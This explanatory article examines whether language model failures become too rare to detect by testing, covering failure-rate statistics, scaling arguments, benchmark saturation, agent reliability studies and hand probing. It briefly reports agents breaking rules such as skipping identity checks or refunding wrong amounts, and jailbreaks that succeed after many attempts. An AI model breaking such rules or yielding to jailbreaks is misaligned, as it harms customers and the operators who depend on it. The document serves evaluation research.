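# Whether language model failures can become too rare to detect by testing

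## What a failure rate is

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and writes a reply. Some replies contain mistakes, such as a wrong sum, an invented reference, or instructions for making a poison that the developer meant the model to refuse. Developers look for these mistakes before release, mostly by sending the model a set of prompts and counting the bad replies. Counting works well while mistakes are common, but some models now complete whole tests without one. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 2025 American mathematics competition on which two models had perfect scores. A model with a perfect score may still err once in a thousand replies or once in a billion, and a test of a few dozen questions would usually give the same result either way.

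### Two sources of chance

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as a function from a string of words to a probability distribution over possible next words (strictly, tokens, which are words or pieces of words). To write a reply, the software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, has the model compute a new distribution, and repeats until the reply is complete. Two people who send the same prompt can therefore get different replies, one right and one wrong.

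A setting called temperature controls how much the replies vary. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt always gets the same reply. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses temperature zero, so only the choice of prompt is random. In ordinary use the temperature is usually above zero, and both the prompt and the reply to it are random.

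A model can reply differently each time it gets the same prompt, which is easy to overlook when a test asks each question once. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes experiments in which a small model, Gemma-3N-E4B-it, received identical prompts many times. Some replies failed even at conservative settings, and the share that failed rose steadily with temperature. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) saw something similar with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model past its own refusals. A model that refuses a jailbreak on most tries can still give usable instructions on another. So a prompt that looks safe after a few tries may still have some probability of failing, which is the starting point of *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*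 (2026).

### Defining the rate

A *failure* is an output that a stated criterion counts as wrong or unacceptable. The criterion must be explicit because changing it can change the failure count. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three nested definitions: harmful replies only; harmful replies plus any that should have been refusals; and all of those plus gibberish. Researchers also choose whether to judge each answer separately or several together. Kim and colleagues ask a model the same question up to 24 times and take the most common answer, so they count a failure only when the majority is wrong or there is a tie.

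The *input distribution* is the set of prompts that queries come from, with the frequency of each. (A query is one prompt sent on one occasion.) Kim and colleagues built theirs by hand from school arithmetic problems. They replaced the names and numbers with blanks and gave each of the roughly 100,000 filled-in versions of a problem the same frequency. Nobody can write out all the prompts a model receives in real use, with their frequencies.

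The *per-query failure probability* is the chance that one sampled reply to a given prompt fails. Jones and colleagues call it the elicitation probability. The simplest way to estimate it is to sample many replies to the same prompt and take the fraction that fail. It depends on the prompt's exact wording as well as its subject. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), a second model reworded harmful queries, and the rewording alone could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

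The *failure rate* is the average of the per-query failure probability over the input distribution. Write D(x) for the frequency of prompt x and p(x) for the probability that a reply to x fails. Then

failure rate = Σ D(x) · p(x)

where the sum runs over every prompt x. Both terms matter, and only p(x) is a property of the model. Suppose a model fails on one programming query in 1,000 and never on anything else. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, and with that mix the failure rate would be about 1 in 24,000. They also cite an earlier study that put the programming share of work-related conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model, at 33%. With that mix the rate would be about 1 in 3,000. The model is the same in both cases, and its failure rate differs by a factor of eight. A failure rate quoted without an input distribution is therefore incomplete,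 though people quote them that way all the time.

An average also doesn't show how failures are spread across queries. The *worst-query risk* is the highest per-query failure probability among a given number of queries. It never falls as queries are added, and it rises whenever a new query is more likely to fail than any before it.

### Two models with the same failure rate

Imagine two models that each fail once in 10,000 queries. The scattered model has a failure probability of 0.0001 on every prompt. The concentrated model always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never fails on the rest. The averages agree:

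- Scattered: 1 × 0.0001 = 0.0001
- Concentrated: 0.0001 × 1 + 0.9999 × 0 = 0.0001

If we test both models on 1,000 randomly drawn prompts, taking one reply to each, every reply has a 0.0001 chance of failing. Each test therefore has about a 90% chance of containing no failures, and no analysis of the failure counts could distinguish the two models.

The scattered model's worst-query risk is 0.0001 however many queries arrive, while the concentrated model's is 0 until a bad prompt arrives and 1 from then on. The chance that a bad prompt has arrived is roughly 1% after 100 queries and nearly 100% after 100,000. The difference matters most when somebody wants to cause a failure. They would have to resend a prompt to the scattered model 10,000 times on average, but once they find a bad prompt for the concentrated model, they can reproduce the failure at will or share the prompt with others.

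The two models also require different testing. Suppose a tester samples ten replies to each of 1,000 prompts. For the scattered model, repeating a prompt is as useful as trying a new one, and the chance of seeing at least one failure in the 10,000 replies is about 63%. For the concentrated model, the nine extra replies to each prompt add nothing, and the chance is under 10%. But if the concentrated model's bad prompts share a feature, such as a particular number or an odd turn of phrase, then probing (choosing or constructing inputs to make a model fail) may find them far sooner than random sampling would. Probing doesn't help with the scattered model, because every prompt is equally likely to produce a failure.

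The fixes also differ. When answers can be compared, as in arithmetic, a developer can have the scattered model answer three times and take the majority. The result can then be wrong only if at least two of the three answers are wrong, which happens about 3 times in 100 million, a very large improvement for three times the computation. Voting doesn't help the concentrated model, which answers a bad prompt wrong all three times. Its developer has to find the bad prompts and either retrain the model on them or block them.

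Real models mix the two patterns. *MortarBench* (2026) tests AI agents on mortgage applications. One Gemini model was 10.7 times as likely to get a second version of a question wrong when it had gotten the first version wrong. If its errors had been purely scattered, the ratio would have been 1.

### Why a rare failure can matter

Jones and colleagues say that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries. *Deployment scale*, the number of queries a model handles in real use, is much larger. Chatterji and colleagues counted 2.627 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. CTV News reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had passed one billion active users.

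The expected number of failures is roughly the number of queries times the failure rate. At a rate of one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 queries will probably find no failures, while 2,627 million messages a day would produce about 263,000. At one in a billion, the same number of messages would still produce two or three failures a day. This calculation assumes that the failure rate stays fixed and that queries are independent, and neither assumption is quite true.

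Hardly anyone will notice if a model gets two or three sums wrong a day, but even one set of working instructions for a chemical weapon is too many. For failures that serious, the relevant quantity is the chance of at least one among all the queries. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk and compute it as 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over the queries, where p is each query's probability of failure. If p is one in a million for every query, the aggregate risk is 0.1% over a thousand queries, 63% over a million, and above 99.99% over ten million. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language account of the same research, gives the example of a jailbreak that fails in thousands of attempts during testing and then works after about a million in deployment.

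Wu and Hilton point out that a shift in the input distribution can make failing inputs much more common, especially when an adversary chooses the shift. Parulekar and Liu (2026) similarly observe in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the rarity of a failure is often relative. A prompt that one user in a billion would enter by accident can be all over the internet a day after somebody posts it. That would sharply raise the concentrated model's failure rate without any change to the model.

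### What "too rare to detect" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three situations, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The mildest is that no failure appears in a test of affordable size. When the failure rate is far below 1/n, as Wu and Hilton explain, the share of failures among n random queries is almost always zero, and a zero cannot tell a rate of 1 in 10 billion from one many orders of magnitude smaller. Kim and colleagues met this in practice. On some of their arithmetic problems certain models failed so seldom that the budget did not allow a reliable estimate, and they left those pairs of model and problem out of the results. (A clean test does put a ceiling on the failure rate, though often a disappointingly high one.)

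A test can also produce failures, but too few to measure the rate. Kim and colleagues calculate how many queries are needed for a model that fails once in 100,000 queries. The standard error of the estimated rate, meaning its typical random error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the failure rate and n is the number of queries. Reducing this error to one in a million takes about 10 million queries. A test of 100,000 queries would contain one failure on average, and could easily contain none or two, so a developer who sees a single failure learns that it can happen but very little about how often. Ten million queries would contain about 100 failures, and that count typically varies by about 10, which leaves an error of about 10% in the estimated rate.

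The strongest claim, that no method finds the failures, is much harder to support, because testers can search for failures as well as sample typical queries. A tester who knows where to look may find in an afternoon a failure that never appeared in a million typical queries. Parulekar and Liu report that methods that search for a triggering input often find none for the rarest events, so the estimated probability is zero. But when one search finds nothing, another method may still succeed. Wu and Hilton used the appearance of a chosen token as a stand-in for a failure and allowed each of their methods 65,536 runs of a small model. They knew the true probabilities, between one in a billion and one in 100,000, because they had separately run the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. The events were too rare for random sampling to detect in the smaller number of runs, but it could count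 them in the larger number. A model that fails only when the prompt contains one particular 20-digit number would be a better candidate for a failure that no method can detect. Sampling would not find the number in any realistic time, and a search would need some clue in the model's behaviour or internal workings.

Whether a test detects any failures depends on the failure rate, the number of trials, how the tester chooses the trials, and how reliable the grader is. The grader, which may be an answer key, a program, a person or another model, decides whether an output is a failure. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a thousand typical queries will produce 0.1 failures on average, and a hundred thousand will produce ten. If all the failures occur on a recognisable type of prompt that makes up one query in 100, a tester who sends only that type can expect ten failures from a thousand queries.

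Because the trials were chosen this way, 1 prompt in 100 failed in the test, although the rate in ordinary use is still 1 in 10,000. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), developers' tests before release generally consist of prompts picked for being difficult, severe or adversarial, so a raw failure count from such a test does not estimate the rate that users will encounter.

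An inaccurate grader can spoil even a large, well-chosen test. Suppose the grader catches every real failure but also marks one good reply in 1,000 as bad. Among 100,000 typical replies, it will flag the ten real failures and about 100 good replies, and someone will have to read them all to tell them apart.

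## Why errors become rare as language models improve

Developers first train a language model to predict text. A program shows the model a passage, the model gives a probability to each possible next token, and the program adjusts the model to raise the probability of the actual next token. The average prediction error is the *loss*. People often quote it in bits per character, as if the model guessed one character at a time. If the model gave the actual next character a probability of 1/2, that character adds 1 bit of error. A probability of 1/4 adds 2 bits, and a probability of p adds −log₂ p bits.

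In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern used this measure to explain why a model's mistakes become rarer and subtler as it improves. The essay is about GPT-3, which was then OpenAI's newest and largest model.

### What a model learns first

A model that gives all 256 possible bytes the same probability has a loss of 8 bits per character. Gwern describes how training then lowers the loss, roughly as follows.

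| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing | Random bytes |
| About 5 | How often each letter and the space occur | Gibberish made of letters and digits |
| 3 to 4 | Words, plurals, punctuation | Correctly spelled nonsense |
| Under 3 | Which words occur near each other | Nonsense on a consistent topic |
| About 2 | Some grammar and word order | Sentences that mean something, though some are false |
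| 1 to 2 | Pronouns, genres | Text that sounds human for a few sentences |

The early progress is fast because every line of text has dozens of letters to learn from. Any particular word appears less often, and passages that depend on knowing what happens to ice cream in a freezer are rarer still. By the time the model writes sentences that make sense, its loss has fallen from 8 bits per character to about 2. Gwern estimates that humans score about 0.7 bits on the same prediction task. The remaining gap of only about 1.3 bits per character therefore covers everything that still separates the model from a human reader, including understanding cause and effect, understanding other people's motives and keeping a story consistent.

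Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". Suppose one model understands gendered pronouns perfectly, and another is identical except that it guesses "he" or "she" at random. The second model gives "she" a probability of 1/2, which adds 1 bit of error. The sentence is 73 characters long, so the average error rises by 1/73, or about 0.014 bits per character. Any reader would notice if Janelle became "he", but the average error barely changes. Most sentences don't contain such a choice, and if one came up every 10,000 characters, guessing would add only 0.0001 bits per character. Gwern estimates that errors such as describing someone as alive and then as dead ten sentences later account for less than ten-thousandths of a bit.

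A model can avoid some of these errors by memorising common phrases and sums. It can probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, but text from the whole internet contains far more, so the general method eventually predicts better and takes less space. Memorising helps even less with errors of logic and common sense, because each one tends to arise in a passage unlike any the model has seen. Gwern concludes that a model whose loss keeps falling must at some point learn something like reasoning, and that the last fractions of a bit of improvement are the most valuable. Gwern sees a similar pattern in people. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug or climb the stairs, but people differ in the rare decisions, where one mistake among the millions of decisions in a lifetime can put somebody in prison.

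Gwern also gave reasons for doubt. The world might not have enough text for a model to learn from such faint signals. Training might also keep improving the model's stock of facts and surface patterns without the model ever learning to reason. Gwern concluded from GPT-3 that neither problem had stopped progress so far.

Errors cannot fall to zero on every task, because some text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader. Majumdar (2026) argues in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that each task has a reliability ceiling, which depends on how much the context can reduce uncertainty about the right output. If a user asks for a short summary and doesn't say how short, no model can be sure of getting the length right. An addition problem has one right answer, so its ceiling is presumably 100%, and Majumdar's argument is consistent with failures on it becoming extremely rare.

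### The loss can hide important differences

In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the pseudonymous language modeller nostalgebraist accepts most of this argument, but imagines that most of the abilities people care about lie in the last sliver of loss, just above the part that nobody could predict. Two models could then differ enormously in ability but so little in loss that "we'd need vastly larger validation sets" to tell the difference from sampling noise. (A validation set is text that developers keep out of training and use to measure the loss.) Because random error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, a difference ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much text to detect.

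A tester who already suspected that the model had trouble with pronouns could avoid the problem by testing them directly. Given 100 sentences like the one about Janelle, the model that guesses would get about half of them wrong.

The loss is also an imperfect guide to failures, because a model trained only to predict text should predict people's mistakes as well as their correct answers. As nostalgebraist points out, predicting text well includes working out which errors a given writer is likely to make, and reproducing them. Developers now train models further to give good answers instead of typical ones. So Gwern's argument explains why a model could become able to avoid rare mistakes, but we can't infer from it alone how often the finished product will make them.

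### Rarer, but no more sensible

Nostalgebraist has a less encouraging view of scaling, based on how the loss is calculated. Raising the probability of the right answer from 1% to 2% reduces the loss by one bit, as does raising it from 50% to 100%. Training therefore mostly improves whatever the model does worst, and the model becomes passable at everything long before it becomes dependable at anything. Abilities develop gradually. The model seems to understand something 10% of the time, then 11%, and we can never say that it simply has the skill and stop checking.

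Language models' mistakes also differ from human ones. Nostalgebraist gives the example of a maths test. A student who gets half the questions wrong may have forgotten half the methods or become tired halfway through. A language model with the same score may be able to do every problem but miss half of them at random, or miss the ones that say "solve for X" when it would have managed "find X". In nostalgebraist's experience, larger models made fewer mistakes of this kind, but the mistakes were no easier to make sense of. One GPT-3 sample began as an accurate encyclopaedia article about a Harry Potter film, drifted into an invented plot in which Dumbledore died and later turned up alive in hospital, and ended as a bland film review.

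Nostalgebraist ran a blog bot that had written 80,138 posts, and moved it to a larger model three times, from 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 6.1 billion. That much experience matters because a casual user will probably miss rare failures. Someone who reads 20 samples has about a 90% chance of never seeing a mistake that occurs once in 200. They could still see failures quite often, because there are many kinds. If a model were prone to 50 unrelated mistakes, each occurring in one sample out of 200, about 22% of its samples would contain at least one.

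Nostalgebraist sums this up by saying that scaling "converges pointwise but not uniformly", comparing it to a Fourier series, which approximates a curve by adding up smooth waves. When the curve is a square wave, which jumps abruptly between two values, the error at any fixed point away from a jump shrinks towards zero as we add more waves, which is pointwise convergence. Uniform convergence would require the largest error anywhere to shrink to zero as well, but next to each jump the approximation overshoots by about 9% of the size of the jump, and extra waves make the overshoot narrower without removing it.

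In the analogy, the points are prompts, and adding waves corresponds to making the model larger. The width of the overshoot is the share of prompts that go wrong, and its height is how badly they go wrong. As the model grows, the failure rate can therefore approach zero while the worst failures stay just as bad. No theorem shows that language models behave this way. In the analogy, a benchmark (a standard test) is a fixed, finite list of points, so pointwise convergence is enough to bring the error on every one of them as close to zero as we like. We would therefore expect a perfect score on an old benchmark whether or not nostalgebraist is right.

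In the same post, Nostalgebraist wrongly predicted that larger models would be useful but banal, would have no kind of intelligence that GPT-3 lacked, and would remain weak at abstract reasoning. Language models now prove new theorems in research mathematics. These models differ from GPT-3 in more than size, because developers also began to train models to reason at length before they answer, but it would be unreasonable to describe them as GPT-3 with the noise removed. By November 2021, Nostalgebraist had already hedged the prediction in a note about early results in which some abilities appeared suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

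The claim about failures doesn't depend on the forecast. A mathematician needs only one correct proof and can discard the failed attempts, as long as someone or something can check them. Success at research mathematics therefore shows what a model can do at its best, but little about how often or how badly it fails on ordinary requests.

### Mistakes left on saturated benchmarks

A *saturated benchmark* is a test on which the best models score so close to 100% that it no longer separates them. Developers have usually blamed the last few errors on mistakes in the answer key and moved on to a harder test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, using questions from fifteen such benchmarks, including school arithmetic, logic puzzles and reading comprehension. They gave each question to several leading models, inspected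 by hand every question that at least one model got wrong, corrected errors in the answer key and removed flawed questions.

On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the apparent failures came from flaws in the benchmark itself. The rest were real, and on most of the benchmarks no model scored 100% even after the questions were cleaned. Gwern and nostalgebraist would both recognise some of these mistakes. In one question, a person stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink", and the model is asked what "it" refers to. Most of the models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, chose the pen instead of the coffee.

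These models date from January 2025, and newer ones may well answer the coffee question correctly. A correct answer to one published question would show little, because developers can train on that question. The more lasting finding is that people had been dismissing real failures as noise when models scored around 95%, even though failures were still fairly common at that level.

### Whether better agents are more reliable

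In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger and more instructable language models had become less reliable in some respects. Work on newer models gives a more mixed answer. The broadest comparison comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents, meaning that the models could use tools and take actions. One benchmark, GAIA, had 165 research tasks that involved browsing and handling files. The other, τ-bench, had 26 customer-service tasks such as changing a booking. (It originally had 50, but 24 contained errors.)

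Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so differences between attempts came mostly from sources such as rounding and server load. They also reworded each task five ways, introduced faults in the tools, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were. They averaged the resulting scores for consistency, robustness and predictability to get an overall reliability score between 0 and 1.

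Repeating a task shows whether an agent can do it reliably or only some of the time. If an agent has an independent 90% chance of success on each of five attempts, it has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 59% chance of succeeding every time. Rabanser and colleagues found a substantial gap between these two rates in every model they tested. They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more from one run to the next.

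Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team runs, lists agents whose average accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but whose reliability scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87. On GAIA alone, accuracy and reliability are almost unrelated. Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA* page lists one agent with 25.7% accuracy and a reliability of 0.82, and another with 79.2% accuracy and a reliability of 0.84. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

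Failures are nonetheless becoming rarer. The first of those two agents failed on about 74% of attempts and the second on about 21%. The reliability score doesn't show this because the researchers designed it to be independent of accuracy. For example, they measure the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Agents that succeed 5% and 95% of the time both score 0.81, although theYsecond fails one nineteenth as often. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. As a model gets better at a hard task, its consistency should therefore fall before it rises, which may explain some of the inconsistency of larger models.

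Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a capable enough model would automatically be reliable. They agree that this is true at 100% accuracy, but reply that agents are nowhere near it. That is fair for the agents they tested, though even the best of those failed on a fifth of its attempts, which limits what we can learn about rare failures from the results.

Their data on rule-breaking bear more directly on nostalgebraist's claim. The model GPT-4o checked records of the agents' work for violations such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. On Princeton's tracker, the least accurate agent broke a rule on 33% of tasks and the most accurate on 1%. The tracker also scores how mild the violations were, with 1 as the mildest. The most accurate agent scored 0.88, but two agents with accuracies of about 79% scored 0.47 and 0.50, while two much weaker ones, with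 accuracies of 27.9% and 44.2%, scored 0.73 and 0.69. So violations became much rarer as accuracy rose, but it is far from clear that they became milder. The comparison is rough because the better agents committed so few violations that each of their mildness scores is based on only a few cases.

### Small changes and long answers

A model can also look reliable on one wording of a request and fail on another. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score, reliable@10, which requires success on ten slightly different versions of an instruction. For instructions about word count, GPT-5 scored 96.0% on ordinary accuracy and 88.0% on reliable@10, while Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, scored 83.1% and 40.0%.

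Those falls are smaller than they would be if every version were equally hard and the failures were independent. In that case, GPT-5 would succeed on all ten about 66% of the time and Qwen3-32B about 16% of the time. The models must therefore be failing repeatedly on some instructions and hardly ever on others. The stronger model did better in both respects, which fits Gwern's account. A few older comparisons found the opposite. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025), which tests whether models can tell impossible events from merely improbable ones, smaller models beat larger ones in some model families.

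People aren't good at guessing which inputs models will get wrong, either. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pools results on using language models to mark short written answers. Models were not reliably worse at marking the questions on which human markers disagreed, and they had difficulty with some answers that people marked consistently. This supports the part of nostalgebraist's argument about the maths test. Testers who check only the inputs that people would find difficult may miss some that models get wrong.

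Error rates also depend on the length of the answer. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) separates false claims in long factual answers into those that come from what the model doesn't know at the start and those that come from its accuracy deteriorating as it writes. In larger models, the initial gap was up to 7.0 times smaller, but the deterioration was up to 39 times greater. Some of this was probably unavoidable because the smallest models had little accuracy to lose. On one test, the evidence supported only 8.7% of the claims made by the smallest Qwen3 model. Even so, a short test could make a large model look more accurate than it would be on a long report.

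### Do the remaining failures repeat?

Whether the remaining failures are scattered or concentrated affects how hard they are to find, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured something close to this. Their interest was in whether advanced AI would fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They divided each model's error into *bias*, the part that is the same on every attempt, and *variance*, the part that changes:

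error = bias² + variance

They call the share of the error that comes from variance its incoherence. The simplest case is a question with a right and a wrong answer. If the per-query failure probability is q, the squared error averages q, the squared bias is q², and the variance is q(1 − q). Over a set of questions,

incoherence = Σ q(1 − q) / Σ q

This comes to 0.9999 for the scattered model described earlier, which has q = 0.0001 on every prompt, and 0 for the concentrated model. Hägele and colleagues used a version of this measure for coding tasks and a logarithmic version for multiple-choice questions.

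The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes. In every model, failures became more incoherent as the reasoning got longer. Among answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning were also more incoherent, although about equally accurate, so the fact that hard questions take longer doesn't fully explain the trend.

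Hägele and colleagues grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their errors were less incoherent than smaller models' errors on the easy questions but at least as incoherent on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

Some critics think people have read too much into these results. According to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the everyday meaning of the word. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the results also fit a hypothesis that has nothing to do with the models tested. The formula itself could account for at least part of the trend on hard questions, because incoherence on a single question is 1 − q, which rises automatically as a model improves from always failing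 to sometimes succeeding.

That explanation can't account for the easy questions, where errors became rarer and incoherence fell. The remaining errors there must be increasingly concentrated on questions that the model gets wrong repeatedly. Some of those questions may have a wrong answer key, so a good model would be marked wrong every time. Failures are already rare on easy questions, so they are the better guide here. If the pattern holds for newer models, the remaining failures will increasingly be errors repeated on the same questions, which voting could not fix. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini to each of a set of graduate-level science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change.

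## How failures are found by probing

A model that keeps making the same few mistakes will pass any test that leaves out the questions that trigger them, so testers have to search for those mistakes. They write awkward questions by hand, make small changes to questions the model gets right, send one prompt many times, have a second model write prompts, or run a program that searches for prompts that make the model fail.

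### Questions written by hand

One person can probe a model by hand. The tester thinks of something the model may get wrong, writes a question about it and reads the reply. This produces a list of prompts with bad replies, which anyone can check.

In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tested GPT-2 by giving it sentences to finish. GPT-2 added one trophy to two and got five, and it wrote that someone who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English. Marcus took such mistakes as a clear sign that researchers should consider other approaches to AI.

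In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave the same prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. *My Bet* covers nine that GPT-2 had failed and counts five to seven as now correct, depending on how strict the marking is. Alexander also tried a similar question alongside each, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's examples.

By then Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had collected failures of the original GPT-3 for a magazine article, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020). In one, GPT-3 wrote that a person died after drinking cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice added. In another, it had a lawyer with stained trousers go to court in a bathing suit. Alexander retested six of these failures on the newer version and scored it 4.5 out of 6. He gave half a point for the lawyer story because the lawyer still wore the bathing suit, but the story now included an excuse for it.

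Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that Alexander had retested only failures, and so could detect improvement but not deterioration. They reran 80 of their prompts, including those the original GPT-3 had got right. The success rate was 50%, up from 45% in 2020, but some answers had got worse. One prompt described six frogs on a log, then had two leave and three more join. The old version's answer was seven, which is correct, and the new version's was five.

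Retesting only failures also exaggerates progress, because some prompts that fail once will succeed on a second try with the same model. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, list results for most prompts at two settings, one of them temperature zero. At one setting, the original GPT-3 proposed sawing a door in half to get a dining table through a doorway, and at the other it sensibly proposed taking the table apart. For a prompt about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, it gave a reasonable account at one setting, and at the other it went on to describe the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. Both prompts were among Alexander's six, so the original model could already get at least two of them right.

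The rerun by Davis and Marcus may have erred the other way. A rise from 45% to 50% on 80 prompts could easily be due to chance. They also marked strictly, failing one otherwise acceptable answer about eating soup because it suggested asking the waiter for a fork.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus accepted that some of the listed failures had gone but maintained that the general problems remained. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of new failures within a day if they had unrestricted access to GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Alexander declined because he expected to lose, but he forecast a 66% chance that someone would release a language model before 2030 that made few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning. He suggested beating a ten-year-old child as a possible standard.

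Probing by hand is slow and depends heavily on the tester's guesses about where a model will fail. OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague ran about 150 tests for them. That was enough to find failures in 2020, when the model failed about half the tests. If a model fails once in 10,000 queries, 150 tests will probably reveal no failures unless the tester guesses very well.

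### What hand probing still finds

Alexander also bet a reader called Vitor $100 that by June 2025 an image model would be able to draw at least three of five odd scenes correctly, with ten attempts at each. One scene was an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) reports the results. Alexander declared victory after three months, but professional data labellers found that the model had drawn only one scene correctly. The best model they checked in January 2024 managed two. In June 2025 ChatGPT's 4o model drew all five, and Gwern, the agreed judge, ruled that Alexander had won. When Alexander made the fox prompt harder by adding a newspaper, a basketball and a raven, the same model still made mistakes.

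Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), agreed that Alexander had won the bet, but pointed out that developers can train a model on prompts that have been public for years. Within minutes, Marcus found new scenes that the same model got wrong. It failed four times in a row on one of them, a stage with a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and several other oddities. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

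Failures were not hard to find in 2026. One question that circulated online early that year was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Wunderlich put the question to 53 models in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, and *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, a post about the results, reports that 42 of them chose to walk. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% said drive.

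*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) is a more systematic collection from Google DeepMind. The researchers wrote questions that people find easy and that would make a leading model look absurd if it failed, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The finished test has 544 prompts. Of the 18 models tested, the best five got between 96% and 98% right on a single attempt. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

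This makes Alexander's forecast look reasonable, at least for text. But whether a model makes "few or no" embarrassing errors depends on who is looking for them. If a model correctly answers 97% of the questions that testers chose because models fail them, an ordinary user may hardly ever see a mistake, but a determined critic can still find enough for a blog post.

### What a found failure proves

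A failure found by probing proves that the model can fail on that prompt, but not how often it fails in use. In 2020, Marcus and Davis called their own totals "essentially meaningless" because they had first tried their prompts on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, thrown out those that the game handled well and kept no record of them. Davis described a later collection, *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure", and left out about ten versions of one story that GPT-3 had got right. To turn such lists into a failure rate, a tester would have to weight each failure by how often similar prompts arise in use.

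Marcus concluded from these failures that GPT-3 lacked a *world model*, an internal representation of things and what happens to them, because someone who knew how objects, people and time behave would not make such mistakes. He agreed that a newer model was more likely to get any given question right, but thought this was because it had more text to imitate. He expected testers to keep finding failures as long as models lacked a world model.

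Alexander replied that people fail too. A five-year-old got 73% of Marcus's questions right, against 63% for GPT-3, and nobody would infer that the child lacked some part of the brain. Alexander also argued that the next model had fixed each listed failure within a year or two, so none of them could be an example of something that language models are unable to do. But Alexander conceded that fixes don't prove understanding. A programmer could correct any particular blunder made by ELIZA, an early chatbot that followed simple rules, and it would still have nothing like human intelligence. (Gwern's argument about falling loss gives a separate reason to expect understanding to improve.)

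The inference that language models lack world models looks weaker now. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) tentatively accepts a report that this OpenAI model builds symbolic world models of unfamiliar puzzle environments. Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs such models, regards the result as a vindication, and says the key question is how robust the ability is. The failures of 2020 were therefore weak evidence of what later language models could do. Marcus's other prediction, that people would keep finding failures easily, has held up much better.

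Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, which is what a system knows, from *performance*, which is what it does on a particular occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines, with babies as an example. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall. But they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so they do expect things to fall, and may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well. Other failures remain when the test is made fairer. Researchers who suspected that a chimpanzee couldn't speak only because of its vocal tract tried to teach it sign language, and it still didn't learn the grammar.

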